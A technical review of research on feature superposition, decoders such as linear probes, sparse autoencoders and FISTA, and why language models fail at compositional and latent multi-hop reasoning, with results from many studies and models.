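Zhu and colleagues designed hyper-connections to improve training. Normalising before each layer, as current models do, lets gradients (the signals used to adjust each weight) pass easily through many layers. But the running sum of layer outputs keeps growing, so each new output changes it less, and neighbouring layers receive nearly identical inputs. Normalising after each layer reduces this problem but weakens the gradients. With hyper-connections, the inputs to neighbouring layers were less alike, and the 7-billion-parameter model trained without the frequent jumps in loss seen in the ordinary model.

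Some ablations suggest that more stable training is only a small part of the benefit of widening the stream. The Qwen Team's design includes a gate that stabilizes training. In a 28-layer model, adding a gate to a single stream lowered the loss from 1.789 to 1.787, while the full design with four streams reached 1.762. Li and colleagues changed how they scaled the stream weights, which cut the largest gradient from 4.10 to 0.12 but lowered the loss by only 0.003.

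Evidence is mixed on whether the benefit of extra streams lasts through longer training. If they mainly speed up learning, an ordinary model should eventually catch up. Zeitoun and colleagues saw this in models with about 240 million parameters. After 12.5 billion tokens, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) was 14.65 for the ordinary model and 14.55 for the model with four mHC streams. After 100 billion tokens, it was 12.15 for the ordinary model and 12.16 for mHC. Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about as many tokens per parameter as that longer run, and its loss was still 0.03 lower than the ordinary model's. The gain may therefore disappear only in small models or in Zeitoun and colleagues' training setup.

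Another explanation is that later writes drown out early ones, because normalisation shrinks an early layer's contribution as the sum grows. The Qwen Team traced how much each layer contributed to the inputs of later layers in a 20-layer model with four streams. One stream received most of its content from the first layer and then changed very little. The first layer's token-mixing output made up 13.8% of the input to attention in layer 15, compared with 2.0% in a matching model with one stream. All five models they checked had one such long-range stream, while the other three streams mostly carried recent outputs. They didn't remove the long-range stream to see how much of the gain depended on it.

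Evidence from a different design, Attention Residuals, also suggests that selecting among earlier outputs is useful. This design keeps every earlier layer's output and gives each layer its own weighted combination of them. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reached a loss of 2.0322, almost the same as eight ordinary streams at 2.0323. In the Qwen Team's 28-layer comparison, it matched the four-stream design at 1.762. Attention Residuals and multi-stream designs both store more than an ordinary residual stream and allow freer selection, but they still give each layer a single input of width d.

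Preserving early signals and reducing interference are hard to tell apart, because a stream with few later writes both keeps an early feature strong and contains fewer features that overlap with it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure how much other active features disturb a layer's reading of a known feature, with one stream and with several. None of the widening studies did this, and none tested models on new combinations of familiar features. They scored the language models on loss and on general benchmarks such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, where a better score could come from any of these causes.

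## Linear decoders on unseen feature combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which outside decoders, the tools researchers apply to a model's activations, still work when familiar features occur together for the first time. They ran the tests in simulations where they knew every feature and its direction.

### How a straight boundary bends

The smallest example has three features in two dimensions, with two features active at a time. Each training input contains either features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. The test inputs contain features 1 and 3, a pair that never occurs in training. Active features have random values between 0 and 1, and the decoder has to predict whether feature 1 is above 0.5.

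Suppose the three directions are again at 120 degrees to each other. A linear probe can be right on every training example if it reads 1 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2. But the three directions sum to zero, so this probe must read −1 on feature 3:

| Active features | Probe's reading | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (training) | z₁ | 100% |
| 2 and 3 (training) | −z₃ | 100% |
| 1 and 3 (test) | z₁ − z₃ | 62.5% |

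If feature 1 is 0.9 and feature 3 is 0.6, the reading is 0.3 and the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as not above 0.5. On the new pair, the probe never produces false positives, but it misses three quarters of the cases where feature 1 is above 0.5.

In the space of feature values, the boundary between yes and no is the flat surface z₁ = 0.5. Compression to two dimensions bends it. For features 1 and 2, the boundary runs from the point 0.5a₁ in the direction of a₂, and for features 1 and 3, it runs from the same point in the direction of a₃. These two parts meet at a corner, but a linear probe's boundary is always a straight line. If that line follows the first part exactly, it continues straight past the corner, and the probe misclassifies points in the wedge between the line and the second part.

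Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for the accuracy at other angles, and their simulations match it. They make a₁ twice as long as the other directions, which raises the accuracy at 120 degrees to 75%. The corner would disappear if a₂ and a₃ pointed in exactly opposite directions, but then features 2 and 3 would cancel when both were active.

The nonlinear procedure that subtracts the smallest reading from all three still recovers both values on the new pair, and it needs no example pairs in advance.

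### From 50 features to 10,000

The larger experiments used 50 to 10,000 features with random directions, ten of them active at a time, and 5,000 training examples. For m features with k active, the width was about 2k log(m/k), just enough for a sparse search to succeed. This gives 47 dimensions for 100 features and about 139 for 10,000.

The question was again whether feature 1 was above 0.5. Feature 1 appeared only with partners from the first half of the list during training, then with nine partners from the second half in the test. It was active in every test example, so half the correct answers were yes and guessing would score 50%.

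It is unclear which other features appeared in the training examples without feature 1. According to the paper, any of them could. *Data Generation*, part of the documentation for the study's code, describes a split in which the test partners never appear in training, which would make them new features and not just new partners. The results fit the paper's description better. With 100 features, one autoencoder learned close approximations of about 90% of the directions, which would be impossible if half the features had been missing from its training data.

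Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes, several kinds of sparse autoencoder, and FISTA, a faster form of iterative soft thresholding. FISTA requires the feature directions as input, so they ran it both with directions learned from the data and with the true ones. They measured recovery by the average correlation between decoded and true feature values, where 1 is perfect. To measure accuracy, they trained the same simple classifier on each decoder's output.

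| Decoder | Recovery | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | below 0.1 with 10,000 features | 83% with up to 500 features |
| Sparse autoencoders | mostly 0.2 to 0.5 | no consistent advantage over the linear probe |
| FISTA, learned directions | 0.98 with 100 features, about 0.3 with 10,000 | 92% with up to 500 features |
| FISTA, true directions | at least 0.95 on familiar combinations | about 97% |

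For FISTA with the true directions, the paper's conclusion gives a lowest recovery of 0.83 instead of 0.95. The 0.83 figure seems to be for new combinations and the 0.95 figure for familiar ones.

When FISTA learned the directions well, it outperformed the linear probe, 92% to 83%. In a separate series with 100 features, the gap was larger (88% to 68%), and every autoencoder did worse than the probe. With thousands of features, FISTA could no longer learn the directions and did worse than the probe.

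The linear probe's poor recovery reflects a limit on all linear decoders, which applies equally to feature combinations seen in training. If features vary independently and by the same amount, the shares of their variance that a linear decoder explains can't add up to more than d, the number of dimensions. With 139 dimensions and 10,000 features, the average share is at most 1.4%, so the average correlation is at most about 0.12. The probe's measured average was 0.07.

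The same probe can do much better on the yes-or-no question because feature 1 is active in every test example. Most of a linear decoder's errors on rare features are false readings on inputs where the feature is absent, and the test contains no such inputs.

### Wrong directions or a weak encoder?

An autoencoder could fail because it learned the wrong directions, or because its single encoding step can't separate features even when the directions are right. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each autoencoder's directions and replaced its encoder with FISTA, an iterative algorithm. Recovery stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 when the directions were also learned using FISTA. They conclude that the autoencoders' learned directions are what limits recovery.

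The learned directions were poor in the larger tests. With 5,000 features, their average cosine similarity to the true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35, for both the autoencoders and FISTA's own learning method. An autoencoder with a ReLU activated about 120 features per input, but only about one of them was among the ten truly active features. Correcting the lengths of the learned directions didn't help.

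The TopK autoencoder, which keeps only a fixed number of its largest readings, doesn't fit this diagnosis. It learned good directions when there were 100 features, with an average cosine similarity of 0.93, but its recovery was only about 0.35 to 0.45 in the experiments that varied the amount of data. FISTA had a recovery of 0.87 on new combinations when it started from the same directions, before any further learning, so the encoder seems to have been the main problem in this case.

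The published versions of the study also differ on what causes the poor results on new combinations. According to the abstract in the August 2026 conference proceedings, the cause is the fixed encoder, and FISTA substantially improves results even with an autoencoder's directions. According to the version listed for the machine-learning conference ICML, the cause is the directions. These explanations could both be right if the encoder limits good autoencoders on small problems and the directions limit all autoencoders on large ones.

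The failure on large problems may partly come from too little data. With 100 features and 1,000 examples, each feature was active about 100 times, and FISTA learned the directions almost perfectly. Learning also worked with 500 features and 5,000 examples, where each feature was again active about 100 times. With 10,000 features and 5,000 examples, each was active only about five times. There were fewer examples than directions to learn, so a decoder could have reproduced the training data by giving each example its own direction. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested up to 100,000 examples, but only with 100 features.

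A stronger encoder isn't enough either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave an autoencoder's encoder an extra hidden layer of 256 units in the three-feature example. The autoencoder reconstructed the training pairs almost perfectly but encoded every example of the new pair as one of the training pairs. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* suggests that autoencoders fail on new combinations because their one-step encoders are subject to the limits of linear reading. But this encoder was nonlinear and had ample capacity for three features, so its failure probably came from what it learned in training.

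### The shortcut in the training pairs

In the three-feature example, feature 3 is active in training only when feature 1 is absent, so a probe can learn to treat feature 3 as evidence against feature 1. In the test, feature 3 is always active. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can learn a shortcut in this example, but they attribute it to feature 1 always occurring with feature 2 in training. Feature 2 is active in every training example, so it gives no information about feature 1.

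More width would not necessarily prevent this. Suppose the three features had perpendicular directions in three dimensions and so did not interfere. Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a probe, would still give feature 3 a negative weight if large weights were penalised, because every training example containing feature 3 has the answer no. The probe could then miss feature 1 on the new pair, features 1 and 3, even though a different probe would read it perfectly.

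Most of the failure comes from the training pairs, and the rest comes from the lack of dimensions. With three equal directions in a plane, a probe trained on all three pairs would do best by splitting the interference evenly between features 2 and 3. It would be right 87.5% of the time on each of the two pairs that include feature 1. The probe trained on only two pairs scored 100% on the one of these it was trained on and 62.5% on the new one. Of the 37.5 percentage points it lost on the new pair, 25 came from not training on that pair, and the other 12.5 came from using one linear probe for all the pairs in only two dimensions.

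In the experiments with 100 features in 47 dimensions, a probe that used the true direction of feature 1 would, by a similar estimate, face interference with a standard deviation of about 0.25 and be right about 80% of the time on new combinations. The trained probe was right only 68% of the time. The 12-point gap probably reflects what it learned from the training examples, including which features accompany feature 1 and how often the answer is yes.

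However, the shortcut did little harm once the features were separated. FISTA with the true directions turns each vector into a list of nearly correct feature values, much as if every feature had its own dimension. The classifier trained on those lists scored 97%, even though its training data had the same biased combinations as the linear probe's. The shortcut therefore seems to do the most damage when features are compressed. When features overlap, a probe has to accept interference from some of them, and it learns to accept interference from features that never accompany feature 1 in training, because that doesn't hurt its training performance.

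More flexible networks can fail even without compression. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* describes networks that had to draw a spot at a given position. They received the horizontal and vertical coordinates as fully separate inputs, but still failed on combinations that were missing from their training data.

*Beyond Decodability* reports that image models trained from scratch often have features that a linear probe can read in familiar combinations but that lack the additive structure needed for new combinations. This structure appeared only when the training data were highly diverse.

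Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) apply a much stricter standard in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. A linear readout trained on some combinations must be right on all the others, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it was trained on. One permitted kind of set contains a starting combination and, for each concept, a copy in which only that concept changes, so no concept can serve as a proxy for another. For concepts with two possible values, Uselis and colleagues prove that the representation must be a sum of one part per concept, and that changing different concepts must shift it in perpendicular directions.

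Under this standard, d dimensions can hold at most d such concepts, which rules out superposition. But the theorem covers every combination of concept values, while superposition relies on most features being absent most of the time. Three families of image models (CLIP, SigLIP and DINO) only partly met the theorem's conditions. The closer their representations came to meeting them, the better linear readouts did on unseen combinations. This correlation supports a link between overlap and failure on new combinations, but more diverse training data could improve both the representations' fit to the conditions and the readouts' accuracy.

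### From outside decoders to later layers

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared decoders on two language models, Pythia-70M (width 512) and Google's Gemma-2-2B. For Pythia, they used eight text-classification datasets, with 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. They trained the Pythia autoencoders on only 50,000 tokens, so these autoencoders may not show what this kind of decoder can do.

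Unlike the simulations, these tests don't deliberately withhold any combinations of concepts. The study's evidence about new combinations therefore comes only from the simulations, which assume that a new combination produces the exact sum of its features' directions. Some evidence from image models supports this assumption. Klindt and colleagues found that the vector for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of the vectors for separate pictures of each, and they saw the same pattern in a set of ten examples.

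Even if the assumption holds in language models, an outside decoder can fail where a later layer succeeds. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, for example, studies a two-layer transformer trained to retrieve facts such as where Bob lives. The first layer writes an "address" for each fact, roughly the sum of a part for the person and a part for the relation. The second layer uses these addresses to find the right fact every time. Linear probes read the addresses perfectly, but sparse autoencoders missed the additive structure.

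A researcher training an autoencoder has to infer feature directions from activations alone. In a transformer, the layers that write features and the layers that read them train together on the same task, so a later layer can learn suitable reading weights without reconstructing a full list of features. Poorly learned directions in an autoencoder are therefore weak evidence that later layers have the same difficulty.

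The encoder's failure may be more relevant, because an MLP layer starts reading in the same way and also learns from familiar combinations. The layer could therefore treat a new pair as a familiar one, as the larger autoencoder did. FISTA's success with the true directions shows that the information can survive compression. But FISTA used up to 100 rounds of correction, and a model has a limited number of layers for anything similar.

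The simulated vectors were also unusually narrow for the number of active features. With ten active features of the kind in these experiments, a single dot product with the true direction would need about 2,100 dimensions to reach 97% accuracy. That is 15 times the width used for 10,000 features, but only about half the width of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. With 100 active features, accuracy at 4,096 dimensions would be about 93%. A language model with a few dozen active features might therefore read new combinations fairly well with single dot products, provided training hadn't taught it to rely on familiar combinations.

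## Whether feature overlap explains models' compositional errors

If interference causes errors on new combinations, a model should fail most often when it has to combine concepts whose directions overlap. Lu and colleagues tested this on small transformers and on language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured the overlap without running the model on the combination. The overlap predicted errors, but it is much less clear whether it causes them.

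### An interference score

Lu and colleagues first estimate a vector for each concept from the residual stream. For a question such as "birth year of the author of *1984*", they take the activations at the last token of two simpler questions, "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell". For a combination of s concepts, the score is the largest value, over the concepts i, of

(1/s) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over all concepts j other than i

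With only two concepts, the score is half the absolute value of their cosine.

Raw activations also reflect things unrelated to the concept, such as prompt format. Lu and colleagues therefore sort the activations into clusters of similar prompts and subtract each cluster's average. For two-hop questions on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, the correlation between the score and a correct answer was −0.21 with this centring and +0.18 without it. The uncentred score did predict errors within groups of similar questions, but the groups differed in both typical overlap and difficulty, which reversed the pattern when all the questions were pooled. This is a reasonable argument for centring, but the model's later layers receive the uncentred vector, so the centred score doesn't directly measure the interference they face.

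### Commands, two-hop questions and foreign languages

The first test used SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained transformers with a residual stream of 8 to 64 dimensions on between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. The total number of training examples was always 100,000. Accuracy on new commands depended on both width and coverage:

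| Share of commands in training | Width 8 | Width 12 | Width 32 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.9% | 70.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 8% | 46.8% | 96.3% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 16% | 76.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| 80% | 96.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Lu and colleagues then ranked the test examples from highest to lowest interference score and used PR-AUC to measure how well this placed the model's errors near the top. PR-AUC is roughly the share of errors among the top-ranked examples, averaged as the list grows until it includes every error. A random ranking has a PR-AUC equal to the model's error rate, and a perfect one has a PR-AUC of 1.

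The two-hop test covered 26 sets of questions, restricted to cases where the model answered both single questions correctly. For the multilingual test, Lu and colleagues compared the vector for an English question with the main directions along which text in another language varies. A high score was supposed to predict that the model would fail on the same question in that language. The table shows a selection of results:

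| Task and model | Accuracy | PR-AUC, random ranking | PR-AUC, interference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, width 8, 8% of commands | 47% | 0.532 | 0.572 |
| SCAN, width 12, 4% of commands | 70% | 0.297 | 0.459 |
| SCAN, width 64, 4% of commands | 79% | 0.209 | 0.319 |
| Two-hop questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 22% | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| Two-hop questions, OLMo-7B | 21% | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Two-hop questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 40% | 0.603 | 0.699 |
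| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | 78% | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Facts in Korean, Llama-3.2-3B | 29% | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Facts in Chinese, Qwen2.5-14B | 76% | 0.237 | 0.226 |

The score beat a random ranking in 29 of the 30 model-language pairs. The exception was Chinese on Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues suggest that this model was trained on so much Chinese that it may retrieve facts in Chinese without going through English.

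The predictions are consistent but weak for individual questions. A correlation of −0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether Llama answers correctly. The paper also reports correlations near −0.9, but these come from averaging accuracy over groups of questions with similar scores, which removes most of the variation between individual questions.

### Controls for difficulty and frequency

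Longer SCAN commands are harder and contain more concepts. When Lu and colleagues compared only commands with the same number of concepts, the pattern mostly held, though it was weaker for commands with two concepts.

They also compared the score with two simple statistics of the training data, the average frequency of a command's concepts and how often pairs of them occurred together. The score correlated most strongly with errors in 11 of 13 settings. This evidence is useful but limited. The comparison doesn't show how well the score predicts errors when frequency is held fixed, and neither statistic measures how closely a new command resembles one from training.

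In another test, Lu and colleagues used 75 models with the same width and training data but different random seeds. They predicted each model's errors from its own scores and from those of each other model. A model's own scores predicted its errors better than another model's scores only about 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. The difference was statistically significant, but its small size suggests that most of the score's predictive power comes from the task and the data, which all the models shared.

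The language-model experiments did not control for frequency in the training data, which are mostly not public. A model may know a rare fact well enough to answer a direct question about it but not well enough to use it in a longer one. If rare facts also have less distinct vectors, the score would predict these errors even if overlap did not cause them.

### Overlap need not prevent a clean reading

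The score compares representation vectors with each other and leaves out the probes. This is a weakness because, as Garg and colleagues showed, even nearly parallel features can be read cleanly.

With only two features, a probe can read one without interference from the other and pick up little extra noise, unless the features are almost parallel. If their directions have length 1 and cosine c, the probe needs a length of only 1/√(1 − c²). At a cosine of 0.5, this length is 1.15, so the probe picks up 15% more noise than it would if the directions were perpendicular. At 0.9, it picks up 2.3 times as much noise as in the perpendicular case.

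Lu and colleagues accept that good probes exist but argue that a model may not have learned them. They prove that if each probe vector is off by a distance of at most η, the extra error is at most η times the length of x. When two features of value 1 are active, x has a length of 1.41 if their directions are perpendicular and 1.73 if their cosine is 0.5, which raises the limit on the error by about 22%. If the cosine is −0.5, the length is 1 and the limit is 29% lower than in the perpendicular case. The score doesn't depend on the sign of the cosine, so this argument supports the score only for positive overlaps, where the effect is modest.

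The SCAN results also suggest that features can overlap even when the stream has enough dimensions to separate them. SCAN commands use only 13 words, so a stream with 32 or 64 dimensions could give each word a direction perpendicular to the others and still have dimensions left for other information. The score still predicted errors at these widths. Doubling the width from 32 to 64 at 4% coverage didn't reduce errors, while doubling the coverage at width 64 removed about four fifths of them. Lu and colleagues also found that models trained on fewer commands gave similar vectors to words with similar roles, so low coverage may cause both the overlap and the errors. Width seemed to matter for the smallest models, but changing it also changed the size of every layer.

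To test causation, researchers would have to change what a later layer reads. Suppose the layer reads concept 1 with a probe b₁, and b₁ differs from the representation vector a₁. They could change a₂, the vector for concept 2, in two ways:

- remove the part of a₂ that b₁ picks up, while keeping the cosine between a₁ and a₂ about the same
- lower the cosine between a₁ and a₂, while leaving b₁ · a₂ unchanged

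If interference causes the errors, the first change should correct many of them and the second should not. Both changes would have to leave the model's answers to the single questions intact, and random changes of the same size would have to correct fewer errors than the first change does. Lu and colleagues did not intervene on the model in this way.

For two-hop questions, the two vectors may never be present together, because the model may finish looking up the author before it starts looking up the birth year. Two similar vectors could also mean that both questions rely on the same layers, which would cause errors for a reason other than feature overlap.

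### Why new combinations favour perpendicular concepts

The theorem of Uselis and colleagues gives a clearer reason why overlap might matter, because it requires different concepts to have perpendicular directions. Training a linear probe with the usual loss tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. If the probe must also give the same probabilities for every permitted training set, every training example has to lie exactly at the edge of this margin. Changing one concept then leaves the probe outputs for the others unchanged, so each probe is perpendicular to the changes in all other concepts. Each probe also points along the change in its own concept, so the changes in different concepts are perpendicular.

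A small example shows how the harm from overlap depends on the training data. Let "black" and "cat" have directions a₁ and a₂ of length 1 with a cosine of −0.5, and train a probe for "black":

| Training inputs | New input | Result for "black" on the new input |
|---|---|---|
| neither, black only, cat only | both | exactly on the boundary |
| neither, black only, both | cat only | correct |

In the first case, the widest margin lies between "neither" and "black only", so the probe points along a₁ and has a threshold of 0.5. When both concepts are present, "cat" lowers the reading from 1 to 0.5. In the second case, the training data include "black" with and without "cat", and the best probe ignores "cat". With a cosine of +0.5, the results are reversed. Only perpendicular directions work equally well for both training sets.

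The overlap causes errors here because the probe was not trained on data that would have led it to correct for the overlap. A better probe exists in the same two dimensions. The theorem separately requires at least one dimension per concept, however many values each concept can take. In small experiments, networks came close to this limit with one common loss but needed about twice as many dimensions with another.

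The pretrained image models had far more dimensions than the tests had concepts. One dataset varied only shape, orientation, size, colour and two coordinates. Adding together one component for each concept explained 40% to 60% of the relevant variation in the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The directions in which the embeddings changed for different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network.

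Uselis and colleagues used linear probes trained on 10% of the combinations to find that this structure correlates with accuracy on unseen combinations. Their proof also assumes that the encoder is fixed and only the readout is retrained, while the layers of a transformer learn together.

### Shared neurons and lost pairings

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025), in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, blame superposition for CLIP's errors about which attribute belongs to which object. They had CLIP match the text "a green square" to an image of a red square and a green circle. The parts of the image that most affected the match included both objects.

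They then measured how strongly 24,576 units in CLIP's vision layers responded to the shapes, colours and positions in 500 simple drawings. One unit, for example, responded to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features that scored higher on the paper's measure of superposition were closer together in CLIP's final embedding, and a simple classifier confused them more often. They call the correlation weak and didn't intervene on any units.

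A bigger problem is that the measure can give a pair a high score even if no unit responds to both features. It adds each unit's preferences for the two features, then sums the results over the 1,000 most selective units, so a pair can score high if many units respond to one or the other. The units are also the outputs of each MLP layer's final linear step, which are the coordinates of what the layer adds to the residual stream. Even perpendicular feature directions would make one unit respond to several features if they didn't line up with these coordinates. The classifier test measures whether CLIP confuses two features, not whether it attaches them to the wrong objects.

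Attribute confusion can occur without any interference. If a single vector simply adds up the features in an image, a red square with a green circle gives

a_red + a_square + a_green + a_circle

and a green square with a red circle gives exactly the same vector. Even with perpendicular directions and perfect readings, the information about which colour goes with which shape is gone. A model can keep it by storing each object at a separate token or by computing new features such as "red square".

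The binding and capacity explanations predict different errors. If binding fails, the model should still report correctly which colours and shapes are present but pair them wrongly, and it should make few mistakes on single objects. Widening the residual stream shouldn't help unless the model also learns to compute the pairings. If interference causes the errors, readings of individual features should get worse, and overlapping colours should cause more errors than well-separated ones. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues didn't distinguish between these cases. The explanations are related, though, because features for every pair of colour and shape use capacity and can interfere with each other.

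### Facts stored in layers that come too early

In a two-hop question, a model has to find the intermediate answer before it can look up the second fact. If it stores the second fact only in its early layers, it may find the intermediate answer too late to look that fact up. Two studies from 2024 made this explanation prominent. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, small transformers learned to combine facts after very long training but failed to combine facts that had not appeared in any combination during training. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran and colleagues copied activations from later layers of language models back into earlier ones, which let the models answer some questions they had got wrong.

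Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, examined this in an eight-layer transformer trained on invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of them in two-hop questions. Its accuracy on new questions depended on which facts these were:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| seen in two-hop questions | seen in two-hop questions | perfect |
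| seen only alone | seen in two-hop questions | improves late in training |
| seen in two-hop questions | seen only alone | near chance |
| seen only alone | seen only alone | near chance |

The intermediate answer became readable by layer 5. When the model answers a single question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. A fact the model has seen only in isolation is therefore available in the lower layers, but the upper layers haven't learned to look it up from an intermediate answer.

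Interference doesn't easily explain this asymmetry, because the facts were random and there is no obvious reason for a fact to suffer much more interference in second place than in first. If layer order is the cause, reusing the lower layers should also help, even without a wider stream. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the model's output through the same layers a second time, with the top four layers sharing the weights of the bottom four. The model then generalised on all four kinds of question, despite having fewer separate weights.

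A second pass could also have helped by cleaning up interference. But Zhang and colleagues also substantially improved accuracy on the failing questions without adding a pass. They trained only the upper layers on the single facts, presented as internal activations instead of tokens. The upper layers seem to have had too little training to use the intermediate answer in the form in which it reached them.

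Storing facts in the right layers may not be enough for a model to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), language models learned invented facts through fine-tuning. The models failed to combine two such facts, even when the training forced the first into earlier layers and the second into later ones. But they succeeded when both facts appeared in the same document or prompt, or when one fact was invented and the other was a natural one from pretraining.

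Larger models don't always work through the steps in order either. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined three-hop questions that a Llama 3 model answered correctly. At the last token, the final answer first became decodable at layer 4.6 on average. The second intermediate answer became decodable later, at layer 7.4 at the token naming the subject and layer 15.3 at the last token. The model may have used shortcuts on some of these questions, or the decoding method may have missed intermediate answers that were present earlier.

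### Combinations missing from training

Another explanation is that models learn to combine only what they have seen combined. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Every person had a friend and an enemy, so the researchers could ask for the birthday of someone's friend. Some people also appeared in training texts that combined two facts, while the rest appeared only in ordinary biographies.

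With the best mix of training texts, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from the first group, even when fine-tuning had never included questions about them. For the second group, accuracy was 1% to 2% under all nine mixes. The model could answer most single-hop questions about this group under several of these mixes, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure.

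The capacity explanation predicts that a wider stream should help, while the coverage explanation predicts that only more combinations will. In Karmim and colleagues' test of model size, which used no combined texts in pretraining, two-hop accuracy for the second group stayed at 1% from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 large, even though the stream's width rises from 768 to 1,280. This favours the coverage explanation, but a model that has not learned to combine facts would probably score 1% with or without interference.

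The 76% may not reflect much reasoning either. Texts that named the intermediate person didn't help on their own (2%), while texts that left the person out did (54% to 71%). The model could have memorised the combined facts. Accuracy on three-hop questions also stayed at 1% to 2%. Karmim and colleagues likewise conclude that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a general method for combining facts.

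Both the coverage and layer-order explanations predict that a model will fail on people whose facts it has seen only separately. Looping can be used to distinguish the two explanations because it adds no new combinations to the training data. It worked in Zhang and colleagues' small model, which suggests that missing combinations cause failures partly because ordinary transformers need them to learn each fact again in the upper layers.

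### What larger models can do without writing

Recent language models are much better at combining facts without any written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the number of representatives a state has in Congress. The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two-hop accuracy | Three-hop accuracy |
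|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The companies don't publish enough about these models to show whether width, depth or training data made the difference. Scale alone can improve performance slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that had to answer a two-hop question about birth years with all the necessary facts in the prompt. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, and 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of this advantage. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 answered Greenblatt's two- and three-hop questions perfectly when the prompt contained a table for each step and repeated the problem.

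Performance also varies greatly with the kind of intermediate answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose answer a model might have guessed because the first and last items had appeared together in training. Among questions whose parts they could answer, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country but only 5% when it was a year. Interference could explain this gap if features for years overlap far more than features for countries. Researchers could check this with Lu and colleagues' score.

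Some of Greenblatt's results help separate holding several facts at once from using them in sequence. Claude Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and the age at which someone died, with 86% accuracy. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, accuracy fell to 7%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 89% and 36%. Both tasks require holding two recalled numbers, but the second adds a look-up. The number of steps therefore seems to matter more than the number of facts held at once, as the layer-order explanation predicts. Interference could also explain these results if the errors build up from step to step.

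Adding filler text, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop accuracy from 46% to 60%. This result fits a shortage of working space better than a shortage of layers. Each extra token adds a residual stream but no layers, so filler shouldn't help much if the only problem is too few layers after the intermediate answer. However, the extra tokens also give the model more chances to retrieve the same facts, so the gain doesn't show that interference was the problem.

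The largest recent improvement came with GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model from OpenAI. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. One series asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a capital city's airport is named, and each version described the city less directly:

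| City described by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| its name, Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| its position on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| its position on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| its position on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This was an informal test, but a broader one had a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require a series of steps. Without written reasoning, it could probably solve half of the problems that take people 15 to 40 minutes. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, could solve half of the problems that take people about three minutes.

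Subramani suspects that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly, and *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes reports that it does. Looping would let the model retrieve facts from early layers more than once, as Zhang and colleagues' small model did. But Astra surely differs from Sol in many other ways, so we can't conclude from the comparison that looping caused the improvement.

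### Writing the intermediate answer down

Models do much better when they can write out their reasoning. If a model writes "George Orwell" before recalling the birth year, the name becomes new tokens in the text. Their embeddings enter the first layer without the other features that were active alongside the name when the model first worked it out.

Writing out the intermediate steps removes the interference, gives the model all its layers again, and turns an unfamiliar two-hop question into two familiar single-hop ones. The capacity, layer-order and coverage explanations all predict that this will help, so its success doesn't favour any of them. It can also help with binding, because a sentence such as "the red square is on the left" gives each object its own words.

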